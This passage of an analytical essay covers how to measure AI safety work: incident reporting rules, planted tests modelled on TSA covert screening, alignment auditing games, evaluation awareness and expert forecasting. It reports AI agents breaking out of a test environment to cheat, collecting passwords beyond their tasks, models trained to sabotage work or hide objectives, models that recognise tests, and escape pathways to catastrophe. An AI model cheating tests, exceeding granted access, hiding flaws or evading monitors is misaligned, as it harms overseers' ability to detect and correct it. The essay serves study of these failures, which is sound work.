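SB 53 leaves out much of the evidence that near misses provide, because three of the four categories in its definition of a critical safety incident require death, injury or harm from a catastrophe to have already occurred. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to evade controls in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A nuclear regulator with a similar rule would have received a report about Three Mile Island but not about the earlier stuck valve at Davis-Besse. According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, California officials said the Hugging Face break-in did not meet the threshold for mandatory reporting.

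GovAI recommends that governments require reports of near misses, including those during training and internal use, and commission independent investigations of the serious ones. It also suggests trying "safe harbor" arrangements, which would protect developers who report early and candidly. These arrangements borrow the most successful part of the aviation system. But pilots report as individuals, while AI incident reports generally come from companies, which must consider investors and competitors. Protecting employees who report directly would probably help more than protecting only their employers.

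The federal government has asked for more, though without legal force so far. In October the White House's AI task force said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and it put an official in charge of designing the disclosure process. Shortly afterwards, the federal agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published voluntary guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). (The Trump administration calls AI "super intelligence.") The guidance defines a control incident as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that compromise its operator's controls. It defines a near miss as an event that carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming a control incident.

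By these definitions, OpenAI's September breach was an incident, not a near miss. It was at most a distant precursor to a catastrophe. The guidance calls for companies to score the severity of their incidents but leaves a common scale to future work, so there is still no equivalent of the NRC's one-in-a-million threshold.

### What a precursor analysis of AI would need

A scale like the NRC's depends on an accepted model of how an incident could lead to a catastrophe. Nuclear engineers broadly agree on how a core melts, but no similar agreement exists on how an AI incident could become a catastrophe, and rough guesses are too uncertain to replace an accepted model.

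Suppose an agent has escaped onto the internet. To cause a catastrophe, it might have to get enough computing power to keep running, avoid being shut down, and then do enormous damage before anyone could stop it. If an expert puts the probability of each step, given the steps before it, between one in ten and one in a thousand, the chance of a catastrophe is between one in a thousand and one in a billion. On the NRC's scale, the escape could be a significant precursor, or the chance of catastrophe could be a thousand times too low for it to count as a precursor.

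Researchers have started building the model. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) discusses a 60-page report on the risk that Claude Opus 4 would sabotage people's work. Anthropic spent six months on the report and identified nine representative pathways to catastrophic harm. The next step would be to divide each pathway into stages and estimate how often current safeguards fail at each stage.

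Those estimates would go out of date quickly because AI developers replace their models every few months. A reactor can run for decades with much the same equipment, so old data on its generators remain useful. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* acknowledges that new complexity at each level of capability makes it hard to build safety arguments as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. Unlike a generator, a misaligned model might also choose when to fail, behaving well until it found a situation in which several safeguards were weak at once. Multiplying the safeguards' average failure rates would then greatly understate the danger.

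OpenAI concluded that the agents in July were mainly trying to cheat on a difficult test. Their success is strong evidence that containment and monitoring were inadequate, and an agent with worse aims could have exploited the same gaps just as easily. The same success is weaker evidence that models seek power for its own sake, although some of the agents started collecting access and passwords that their tasks didn't require.

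### How incidents can redirect research

Developers can learn from an incident which safeguard failed and what to fix, even if they don't know the probability of a catastrophe. In the test behind the July break-in, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board during the incident. This suggests agents were most likely to misbehave when they were stuck. OpenAI is now training models to ask for help or stop safely when a task is broken or impossible, and to distrust instructions from other agents that have no authority to give them.

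Incidents can also show that existing tests are inadequate. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how staff using a new model internally saw kinds of failure that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI paused access to the model and built new tests based on those failures. It then put the model back into situations where the model had misbehaved, with a new monitoring system in place. The system caught considerably more of the misbehavior, and OpenAI judged everything the system missed to be low severity.

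A good way for a funder to compare research projects is to replay known incidents and ask whether each proposed method would have prevented them, detected them or stopped them sooner. But the replay has to include incidents that the method's inventors haven't seen. OpenAI found that its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. By the time OpenAI checked this, however, its researchers knew what had happened and had used that knowledge to improve their monitors for the investigation, so the result may be too favorable.

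Incident reports will also push research toward failures that are easy to notice. Agents that crash a server or file visa applications leave obvious traces, while a model that quietly does worse work on safety research might leave none. If funders relied only on these reports, they would spend too little on detecting that kind of sabotage.

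## Red teams and planted tests

Incident reports leave out failures that nobody notices, such as a dangerous item that gets past an airport screener. An evaluator can count these failures if she plants the items herself.

A detection rate is the share of threats that are found. In ordinary work, nobody can calculate it because nobody knows how many threats were missed. If an evaluator sends 50 dummy bombs through a checkpoint and screeners stop 30, she knows they missed 20, so their detection rate was 60%.

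A planted test also needs clean cases, where nothing has been planted, so that the evaluator can count false alarms. An auditor who called every AI model misaligned would never miss a misaligned one. An airport screener who took every bag apart would likewise catch everything, but would bring the airport to a halt.

Red teams often plant threats too, but they choose whatever seems most likely to get through. That makes them better at finding weaknesses than at estimating how often an ordinary attack would succeed.

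### Sixty-seven failures in seventy tests

Homeland Security red teams smuggled mock explosives or banned weapons past TSA screeners in 67 of 70 tests, according to the ABC News report *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports* (Fishel, Thomas and colleagues, 2015). In one test, a red team member set off an alarm, but the screener who patted him down missed the fake bomb taped to his back.

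The 70 tests were far from a random sample of attacks. If they had been one, the true detection rate would probably lie between 1% and 12%. In 2013 John Pistole, then head of the TSA, had called the testers "super terrorists" because they knew the screening procedures exactly and could hide things better than any real attacker. Clumsier attackers would presumably be caught more often, so the detection rate for real attacks would be higher. But taping something to one's back takes no special skill, and a real group needs to find only one weakness that works.

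Evaluators can also repeat planted tests to see whether spending has helped. In *Identifying, Resolving, and Preventing Vulnerabilities in TSA's Security Operations*, Bumgardner (2019) told Congress about tests of checked baggage by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general. Between a first report in 2009 and a second in 2014, the TSA spent $540 million on baggage screening equipment and $11 million on training. The tests found no improvement, which the number of bombings could not have shown because it was zero throughout.

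### The test bag

The TSA also runs its own covert tests, and in 2019 GAO audited two TSA offices that conduct them. One of them, Security Operations, had local airport staff test their own screeners and sent headquarters teams to repeat some of the tests. The headquarters teams had no connection to the airports, so they could keep their tests secret more easily. If both groups were measuring the same thing, they should have found similar detection rates.

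GAO compared the detection rates recorded by local staff and headquarters, using about 12,000 tests from fiscal year 2017 and 3,600 from the first half of fiscal year 2018. For checked baggage, the two rates were close enough to meet the TSA's standard for reliable results. At passenger checkpoints, local staff recorded higher rates than headquarters in every six-month period, and the gap was too large to meet the standard. The rates are classified.

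GAO's auditors saw some likely reasons. At one airport, the official in charge of testing routinely stood at the checkpoint during tests. At another, a screener said he and his colleagues often knew a test was under way because officials always hid the dummy weapons in the same bag. About 80 local teams also put together their own test items, partly from things they had bought, so some tests may have been easier than others.

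Suppose screeners catch 50% of threats when they suspect nothing and 90% when they know they are being tested. If they recognize three quarters of the local tests, the airport will record a detection rate of 0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 50% = 80%, while a real attacker faces a rate of 50%. Running more tests would make the 80% figure more precise but bring it no closer to 50%.

The TSA reported the local figures to the White House budget office every quarter as a measure of screener performance. From the 2018 fiscal year, it also judged airport security directors partly on the gap between local and headquarters results. This gave directors a reason to make local tests more secret. But headquarters notified directors before testing began, so a director could also have closed the gap by warning the screeners.

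The other office, Inspection, was more careful. It picked airports at random and ran 280 tests for one type of hidden explosive at larger airports. Its testers could not return to an airport within a set period. They tested several checkpoints at once and then left, because nothing reliably stops news of a test from spreading once one group of screeners knows about it.

The value of planted tests also depends on what evaluators choose to plant. The TSA's 2016 risk assessment described 20 attacks through PreCheck lanes, where the agency gives a lighter search to travelers it considers low-risk. Security Operations tested 30 scenarios the following year, and only one used a PreCheck lane. Perfect scores on the other 29 would have provided no evidence about PreCheck lanes.

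### Nine vulnerabilities

Finding a weakness is useful only if somebody fixes it. In 2015, the TSA set up an agency-wide process for fixing vulnerabilities, and Inspection then submitted nine. By September 2018, the TSA had not formally resolved any of them with measures developed through it, although it had closed one because an office changed its policy. Three had waited four to seven months for the TSA to put someone in charge. The TSA did take interim measures against some of the vulnerabilities, and only three of the nine directly concerned checkpoints or checked baggage. In June 2019, GAO reported that the process had still not fixed any of them.

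Some test results did lead to a change. Early in 2016, analysts noticed that X-ray operators kept failing to recognize certain kinds of objects. The TSA tried new procedures at several airports, including having passengers take electronics larger than a phone out of their bags. Detection improved, and the TSA adopted the procedures nationwide. Comparing two procedures is probably the best use of planted tests, because evaluators can test both with the same dummy threats, even if those are harder or easier to find than real ones.

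### DNA orders and BioWatch

Companies that make DNA to order can help guard against biological attack by refusing dangerous orders. In 2024 Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt reported that, with the FBI's approval, they had placed test orders for pieces of the 1918 influenza virus with 38 companies, and that 36 of the companies had filled them.

This is strong evidence of a weakness, since the test used the companies' real ordering systems. It is harder to know how a malicious buyer would fare, because companies are supposed to check the customer as well as the order. A biosecurity researcher may look trustworthy because he is, and some of the 36 companies might have turned away someone who looked more suspicious.

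BioWatch is much harder to test. The Department of Homeland Security runs this network of air samplers in more than 30 American metropolitan areas to detect biological attacks. Officials couldn't release a deadly pathogen over a city to see whether the samplers would detect it, so they relied on laboratory tests, harmless substitutes and computer models. In a 2015 review, GAO concluded that the department still lacked reliable information about which attacks BioWatch could detect, and recommended that it not upgrade the system until it had that information.

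BioWatch had raised 149 alarms by 2014, all caused by naturally occurring organisms. Its samplers can therefore detect some airborne organisms, but the alarms are no evidence of how often the samplers would miss an attack.

Alignment researchers are more like BioWatch's evaluators than like the people who ordered DNA, because they too can't safely test their methods on the real threat and have to make a substitute.

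### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one group of researchers trains a model to have a hidden flaw, and others try to find it. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known example, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to do whatever it believed the automated graders used in training would rate highly, even when users wouldn't want it, and to keep this objective secret. Four teams then had three days to work out what was wrong.

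*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) recounts that three of the four teams found the objective. Those three could examine the model's internal workings and its training data. The fourth team, which failed, could only talk to the model.

Access may well have made the difference, but four teams are too few to be sure. If access didn't matter and one team was bound to fail, there was still a one in four chance that it would be the team with the least access. Researchers also can't run the game again with the same people, because they now know the answer.

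AI auditors don't have this problem, because researchers can start a fresh copy every time. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an AI agent played the same game and found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts. In one attempt, it tested its hypothesis that the model recommended bottled water too often by requesting advice about a trip to Switzerland, and the reply included a recommendation to pack bottled water. Single agents tended to fixate on their first ideas, but the success rate rose to 42% when researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings.

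The agents did best when they could search the training data and use tools for reading the model's internal activity, which supports the obvious explanation for the fourth team's failure. But the researchers had also used this game to develop the agents, so the agents may do worse than 42% on a new one. Anthropic reports that a different agent, which holds hundreds of conversations with a model to look for worrying behavior, found 7 of 10 planted behaviors, though a person had to read the many transcripts it flagged.

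None of these results includes a false-alarm rate for whole models. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) gave an auditor five models. Three of them sabotaged work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data, and two did not. An AI agent first produced about 2,100 test transcripts for the audit. Bowman, who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to judge the models.

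Bowman classified all five models correctly, which coin tosses would do one time in 32. He was more than 97% sure about each saboteur and gave each harmless model less than a 50% chance of being a saboteur. The AI agent's reports and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had flagged the right transcripts for the other two, but its averages hid that evidence among thousands of transcripts, many of which showed other odd behavior. Bowman found the evidence by reading the worst-scoring transcripts.

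The saboteurs were easy targets in one important way, because the researchers had not trained them to hide what they were doing. The result is good evidence that an audit like Anthropic's would catch a model that sabotages work openly, but much weaker evidence that it would catch one that tries to hide its sabotage.

### Testing the auditors' tools

AuditBench allows a broader comparison. Sheshadri and colleagues chose 14 behaviors, such as flattering users, inventing citations and quietly favoring Russia's interests. They planted each behavior in four versions of a model, using a different training method for each version, and trained all 56 models not to admit to their planted behavior. An AI auditor then investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses per investigation and succeeded if any of them was right.

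| Tool added to ordinary conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| A second AI writes varied passages for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| A second AI prompts the model to write what a user might say next | 53.2% |
| A second AI writes varied openings for the model's replies | 51.6% |
| Summaries of earlier test conversations | 30.9% |
| Changing the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

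The last result is surprising, because making a model more honest seems like a good way to learn its secrets. But the altered models often confessed to things they hadn't done, and the auditor wasted time on these false leads. Some other tools produced useful evidence that the auditor ignored or misread. A developer who tested only whether these tools' output contained useful clues would have overrated them.

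The auditor's success also depended heavily on how researchers had planted the flaw. Averaged across tools, the auditor succeeded 51.3% of the time with the easiest group of models, which had learned their behavior from documents describing it. The average was 22.2% with the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and had stronger training against confessing. With that group, no tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points over conversation alone. The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and a stronger one might use the tools better.

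*Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* argues that researchers should judge auditing tools mainly by how much they raise an auditor's success rate on standard tests. It objects that people now mostly argue about which kinds of research are promising and defer to a few prominent thinkers who disagree with each other.

A critic replied that great scientific advances bring new concepts, which nobody can score against the old ones, and that chasing scores is why machine learning researchers understand their own systems so poorly. The essay's defender answered that someone with a real insight should be able to solve a problem that nobody else can, as atomic physicists did when they built the bomb. Both are partly right. A funder choosing between two auditing tools should ask for scores, but shouldn't reject early theoretical work for lacking them, since the physicists of 1930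 could not yet have built a bomb.

### Do planted flaws resemble natural ones?

All these scores depend on the planted flaw being about as hard to find as a real one. The hidden objective in the 2025 game came from an elaborate training process that included documents more or less stating what was wrong with the model. An auditor who found one of these documents had most of the answer, but a developer whose model went wrong by accident would have no such documents to find.

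In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much the planting method matters by training small models to have harmless quirks, such as false beliefs about baking cakes or a habit of mentioning submarines in conversations about the military. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, but tools for reading the models' internal activity still found the quirk far more easily in some models than in others.

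Researchers usually add a quirk in a separate step after a model's normal training. When Szablewski and colleagues instead mixed the quirk into part of the normal training, which is closer to how a natural flaw would arise, it was often harder to find. It was usually harder still when they passed it to a second model trained on the first one's answers. They conclude that there is substantial doubt about using current planted-flaw models to judge tools for finding flaws.

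Clumsy planting can also make a flaw harder to detect, as Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) found in *How to train your model organism*. One set of models had a hidden rule for deciding whether to buy a car. Their training had taught them to reply with a single "yes" or "no," so an auditor who asked one of them to explain a decision got no explanation. Wang and colleagues retrained 80 of these models with a gentler method. One tool, which tracks a model's prediction of its next word as it forms, improved most at finding the rule in the models whose general abilities had recovered most.

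An auditor's score on planted flaws could therefore overstate or understate how well it finds natural ones, and nobody knows by how much. Planting flaws in many different ways, as AuditBench does, helps somewhat. If one tool beats another however the flaws were planted, it is probably better at finding natural flaws too, even if neither tool's score is a good estimate of how many it would find.

Researchers can also test auditors on natural flaws that are already known. The essay on auditing suggests checking whether an auditor would have found the reward hacking in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, or the excessive flattery in a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew. Researchers should do more of this, but it has two weaknesses. The tests can't include flaws that everyone missed, which are the ones an audit most needs to find. An AI auditor may also have read about the famous cases during training.

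### Models that recognize a test

Models recognize tests much as screeners recognized the bag. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that someone is testing it. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models a mix of 413 test transcripts and 333 transcripts from real use and asked them which were which.

Each model's score was how often it would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect model would score 1. The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Among the models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest from each company did best. More capable models have come out since, and they are probably better at telling tests from real conversations.

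Li and colleagues measured only whether models can recognize a test when asked. A model with this ability may not use it unprompted, or may not change its behavior if it does. The models also tended to judge a conversation more realistic if a Claude model had written the replies. This could change the ranking of the models, so small differences in score don't mean much.

Still, the error could be large. If a model misbehaves in 10% of real opportunities but never when it recognizes a test, and it recognizes 90% of tests, evaluators will see it misbehave in only 1% of tests. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), one outside evaluator has already declined to judge a leading model's alignment because the model so often remarked that it was being tested.

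The comparison with airport screeners fails in two ways. A screener who recognizes the test bag tries harder, but unlike a scheming AI, she does not want to let a real bomb through on other days. Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse than it is, because if it believes its actions have no consequences, it may do things that it would not do to real people.

The remedies are similar, though. Inspection gave its testers detailed stories about their travels, and AI researchers try to make their scenarios more convincing. Tests that an AI auditor invents from scratch often contain contrived details that give them away. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) describes having the auditor continue a real coding session for several more turns instead.

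Evaluators could also copy the TSA's comparison between local and headquarters tests by running the same scenario in an obvious version and a realistic one, then comparing how often the model misbehaves in each. A large difference would mean that the obvious version can't be trusted. A small difference would be less informative, because the model might have recognized both as tests. Screeners may likewise have noticed some of the TSA's headquarters tests.

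### Estimating how many flaws remain

After an audit, a developer wants to know how many flaws the auditors missed. If two teams worked separately, the overlap between their lists of flaws gives a rough estimate. This method is called capture-recapture, and biologists use it to count animals, for example by tagging and releasing some fish and later checking how many fish in a second catch have tags. Software engineers have long used it to estimate how many bugs remain after an inspection, as *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) notes.

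Suppose one team finds 20 flaws in a model, another finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. Together they have found 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 different flaws. The first team found 10 of the second team's 15, which suggests that it finds about two thirds of all flaws. If its own 20 are two thirds of the total, the total is 30:

estimated total = (first team's flaws × second team's flaws) / flaws on both lists = (20 × 15) / 10 = 30

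So about five flaws remain unfound. This estimate is rough because the numbers are small, and *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) points out that the simple formula is biased for small samples. The usual correction gives a total of 29.5 flaws, with a 95% confidence interval that reaches about 36. The two lists are therefore consistent with anywhere from zero to 11 remaining flaws.

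Shared blind spots are a bigger worry, because they make the estimate too low. If the model has 50 flaws, but 20 appear only after it has worked alone for several days, and neither team runs it for that long, the teams will produce the same lists as before and the same estimate of five unfound flaws. The true number is 25, but the lists would not reveal the mistake. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) examines the method for a related problem, counting what AI agents did when the logs are incomplete. That estimate would also be too low if both logs stopped recording when a server crashed.

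The estimate can also be too high. If one team tests the model's code and the other its conversation, their lists will barely overlap even if the teams have together found nearly every flaw. Counting harmless oddities as flaws can also raise the estimate. If five of the first team's 20 were harmless oddities that the second team didn't list, the corrected estimate would be 15 × 15 / 10 = 22.5, and only two or three flaws would remain undiscovered.

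With more auditors, a developer can use a formula that gives a lower limit. *STADS* (2018), which treats software testing as a search for new species, adds to the number of flaws found an amount that depends on how many turned up only once or twice:

estimated minimum = flaws found + (flaws found once)² / (2 × flaws found twice)

If ten auditors find 40 flaws between them, including 12 that only one auditor found and 6 that exactly two found, the estimated minimum total is 40 + 12²/(2 × 6) = 52. A large number of flaws found by only one auditor suggests that others remain undiscovered. AI auditors make it easy to collect ten lists, but ten copies of the same model tend to miss the same flaws, so a developer should use different models with different tools.

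Planted flaws can serve as one of the lists. Say a developer plants 20 flaws in a model, and the auditors find 15 of them along with 9 natural ones. If the auditors are equally likely to find either kind, those 9 are 75% of the natural flaws, so there are 12 in total and 3 remain unfound. But if they are only half as likely to find a natural flaw as a planted one, the 9 are 37.5% of the natural flaws, and 15 remain unfound.

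## Expert judgment and forecasts that cannot be scored

Nobody can yet measure how much harder natural flaws are to find than planted ones, so a developer who wants a figure has to ask experienced auditors to guess. Funders rely on similar guesses from researchers about which problems matter most and which methods will still work on more capable models. These guesses range from excellent to worthless, and the auditors and researchers often can't tell how good their own are.

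### When to trust an expert's intuition

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who studied how professionals' intuitions fail, and Gary Klein, who studied how they succeed, expected to disagree when they compared their views. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they report that they mostly agreed. They concluded that an expert's intuition is reliable only when the situation contains cues that predict what will happen and the expert has had long practice with quick, clear feedback.

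Nurses who care for sick newborns meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before the blood test came back positive, although at first they couldn't say how. Researchers who questioned them about particular cases found cues that had not yet appeared in the medical literature, a few of which were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Experts who make long-range political forecasts meet neither, and the psychologist Philip Tetlock found that they did no better than untrained newspaper readers.

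Misleading feedback can be worse than none. Kahneman and Klein describe an early 20th-century doctor who often had a hunch that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling the patient's tongue, but he didn't wash his hands, so he infected his patients and his hunches kept coming true.

Experts are also usually good at some parts of their job and bad at others. An accountant may judge unpaid invoices well and signs of fraud poorly. It is hard for anyone to see where her skill ends, because sound and unsound intuitions feel the same. Kahneman once assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He still felt that he understood each candidate even after results from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no value.

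Alignment researchers meet the two conditions for part of their work. Someone who has trained hundreds of small models has probably learned to sense when a training run is going wrong, because she finds out within hours or days whether she was right. She gets much less practice at predicting whether a method will work on the next generation of models, and none at predicting whether it lowers the chance of a catastrophe. A funder should therefore give more weight to her opinion of an experiment than to her opinion of its effect on catastrophic risk, even if she sounds equally confident about both.

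Some of the feedback she gets may also resemble the doctor's. If she trains a model on cases like those in a test and its score improves, her idea will seem to have worked, but the training may only have made the test less informative. The UK AI Security Institute also warns about alignment tasks on which human judgment is systematically flawed.

### Predicting what other forecasters will say

Forecasting tournaments usually score forecasts against what happens, which gives forecasters a reason to be careful and honest. One common measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who gives an event an 80% chance scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 if it happens. Nobody can score a forecast about what would have happened without a program, and a prize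 for correctly predicting extinction would give forecasters no incentive because nobody would be alive to collect it.

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) suggests paying forecasters to predict each other's forecasts. The organizer divides forecasters with strong records into two groups that can't communicate, and rewards each person for coming close to the other group's median forecast. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains that if everyone expects the others to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one to settle on.

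The weakness is that people could also agree on an answer without doing any research. If three forecasters win a prize only when they all give the same number of deaths from pandemics over the next century, they could all say zero. Karger and colleagues show that one person who always does the research can prevent this, provided the others know that such a person is taking part and that careful research leads everyone to the same answer.

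The wording of a forecasting question also matters. Someone may predict more COVID-19 deaths with a mask mandate than without one because she expects governments to impose mandates when many people are dying, not because she thinks masks kill people. Karger and colleagues therefore ask forecasters what would happen if the government imposed the policy immediately, with everything else unchanged. Forecasts about alignment spending need the same precaution, because governments may spend more if AI starts to look more dangerous.

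### How well reciprocal scoring worked

In June 2021, Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 people to predict ten things about 30 June, such as the price of oil, the temperature in Sydney and the number of COVID-19 cases in India. They randomly assigned them to three groups. The first group competed for prizes for accuracy. The second competed for prizes for matching a panel of superforecasters, people who had done exceptionally well in earlier tournaments. The third could win prizes only by lottery. The table gives each group's median error, measured in standard deviations from the lottery group's average. Lower numbers mean greater accuracy.

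| Group | Error in best guesses | Error across the whole range of forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Prizes for matching the panel | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Prizes for accuracy | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| The 17 superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 |

On the main measure, rewarding people for matching the panel worked about as well as rewarding them for accuracy, and on the other measure it worked slightly worse. This is encouraging, but the superforecasters on the panel were competing for accuracy prizes, so people were trying to match forecasts that would soon be checked against outcomes. A panel can't have that incentive on a question that nobody can ever score.

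Karger and colleagues also tried the method on a question without a known answer. In August 2020, two teams of a dozen excellent forecasters estimated how much each of 13 policies would reduce American COVID-19 deaths. The teams' rankings of the policies were very similar, with a correlation of 0.83. Some later studies supported parts of the ranking, such as the low rank of banning only large gatherings. But the forecasters considered a three-week stay-at-home order the most effective single policy, and several studies found only weak evidence that such orders were effective. Those studies often examined less strict orders, however.

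The teams agreed with each other but underestimated deaths in the epidemic as a whole. Their median forecast was 280,000 deaths in 2020 and about 110,000 in 2021. The country recorded almost 379,000 in 2020 and almost 317,000 in the first nine months of 2021.

The main objection to reciprocal scoring is that it rewards agreement whether or not it is correct. Suppose a forecaster believes that a research program would cut the risk of catastrophe by 10%, but expects the other group's median to be 1%. If the penalty is the squared difference, she expects to lose (10 − 1)² = 81 points if she reports her true belief and none if she reports 1%. Karger and colleagues reply that she has little reason to expect bias from people with excellent records. That is a good reply for oil prices, but nobody has a record on catastrophic risk, so she might reasonably expect the others to be wrong in the same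 direction. Even in the COVID-19 exercise, 7 of the 19 forecasters who completed a survey afterwards said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief.

### Bayesian truth serum

The Bayesian truth serum, which Dražen Prelec published in 2004, gives people a reason to state an unpopular opinion. Everyone answers a question and also predicts what share of the others will give each answer. An answer earns a high score if it turns out to be more common than people predicted:

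score for an answer = ln(actual share giving it / average predicted share)

The average here is a geometric mean. A second part of the score rewards accurate predictions.

Suppose a funder asks many researchers whether a method will work on much more capable models. They all start out thinking that the share who privately believe "yes" is either 30% or 10%, with equal probability. A researcher who believes "yes" treats her own opinion as evidence about what others think, so she now considers the 30% case three times as likely as the 10% case and predicts that 25% will say "yes". Someone who believes "no" predicts about 19%. If everyone is honest, the scores are as follows.

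| Share who say yes | Average prediction | Score for "yes" | Score for "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 20% | +0.38 | −0.13 |
| 10% | 19% | −0.66 | +0.11 |

The researcher who believes "yes" can expect 0.75 × 0.38 − 0.25 × 0.66 = 0.12 if she says "yes" and −0.07 if she says "no." Someone who believes "no" can expect about 0.01 for saying "no" and −0.20 for saying "yes." Both do best by telling the truth, even though they know that "yes" is a minority view.

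*Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* describes a test in which people said which brand names and scientific terms they recognized. A third of the items didn't exist, and the paper reports that the scores heavily penalized people who claimed to know them.

Honest researchers can still be wrong. A related method aims to correct for this by choosing the answer that is more popular than people predicted. When asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, many people say yes. Those who know that it isn't also know that most people will get it wrong, so "no" is more common than predicted. On questions with known answers, including doctors' diagnoses of skin conditions, this method made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote, according to MIT News. It works when a minority knows something that the majority doesn't. If no researcher knows whether an alignment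 technique will work on far more capable models, a surprisingly popular answer may only mean that more researchers hold that view than people expected.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In the largest attempt to get careful forecasts of extinction, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts between June and October 2022. It used reciprocal scoring for the long-range questions and paid people for persuasive explanations. The institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports the overall medians. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years.

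| Median forecast for the period to 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

The AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI about eight times as high as the superforecasters did, but they were not a random sample of experts. About 42% of the experts in the tournament had attended a meetup of the effective altruism community, where worry about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Roughly half the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

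Months of discussion changed few minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people look mainly for evidence that confirms their views when there is little risk that events will embarrass them. In support, they note that the participants most worried about AI made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones, and overestimated how worried everyone else was. Another possible explanation is that the format made it hard to change minds. Participants complained that they had to argue in written comment threads and that replies could take more than a week.

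Estimates of very small probabilities also depend on how the question is asked. In a separate survey, members of the public gave a median chance of extinction of 5% when they answered in percentages, but one in 15 million when they answered in odds and saw examples of much rarer events. A member of the institute's staff thought the effect would be weaker among the tournament's participants, but nobody had tested this.

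By 2025, the institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate. Individuals in both groups did no better than two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's.

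Both the experts and the superforecasters had underestimated AI. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, an outcome that the experts had given an 8.6% chance and the superforecasters 2.3%. On three other AI benchmarks, the experts had given the actual result two to four times the probability that the superforecasters had. The four benchmarks aren't independent, because all four scores rose with general progress in AI. The evidence in the experts' favor is therefore probably closer to what a single benchmark provides than to the ratio of about 65 to 1 that comes from multiplying the four together.

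The experts therefore deserve some extra trust about the pace of AI progress. It's much less clear that they deserve it about extinction, which also depends on whether capable systems would be misaligned and whether people could stop them. The institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the short-term questions and their estimates of long-term risk, so a funder who followed the best short-term forecasters would learn very little about whether to be more or less worried.

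*The Promises and Pitfalls of Long-Term Forecasting* (2023) argues that nobody should base policy recommendations on long-term forecasts without conclusive evidence that they are accurate. That standard is too strict, because a government that ignores the forecasts must still act on somebody's opinion of the risk. But it would be a mistake to treat the difference between forecasts of 3% and 0.38% as a measurement.

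### How funders judge long-term projects

Grantmakers who support alignment research mostly judge the applicant's previous work and the reasoning in the proposal, and ask other researchers what they think. The usual defense of this approach is that nothing better is available, since the outcome cannot be observed. Jeff Kaufman replies that most projects have earlier steps that someone can check. This weakens the defense but does not refute it, because someone still has to judge whether those steps bring the project closer to its goal.

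A track record is good evidence that a researcher can do again what she has done before. Someone who has run five careful experiments will probably run a careful sixth. Her record is weaker evidence of whether she picks important problems, because nobody has found out whether the first five experiments prevented any harm.

Funders could make their judgments more consistent even without observing outcomes. Kahneman and Klein describe a study of 29 clinicians who diagnosed patients from the results of a personality test. The psychologist Lewis Goldberg estimated how much weight each clinician gave to each part of the test, then built a formula from those weights to judge new patients. The formula was almost always more accurate than the clinician it imitated, because it gave similar patients similar diagnoses. Goldberg needed the correct diagnoses only to measure accuracy, not to build the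 formulas. A funder could build a formula from its own past ratings and review any application where the formula and the grantmaker disagree. However, the formula would reproduce the grantmaker's prejudices and would be little use for a new kind of research.

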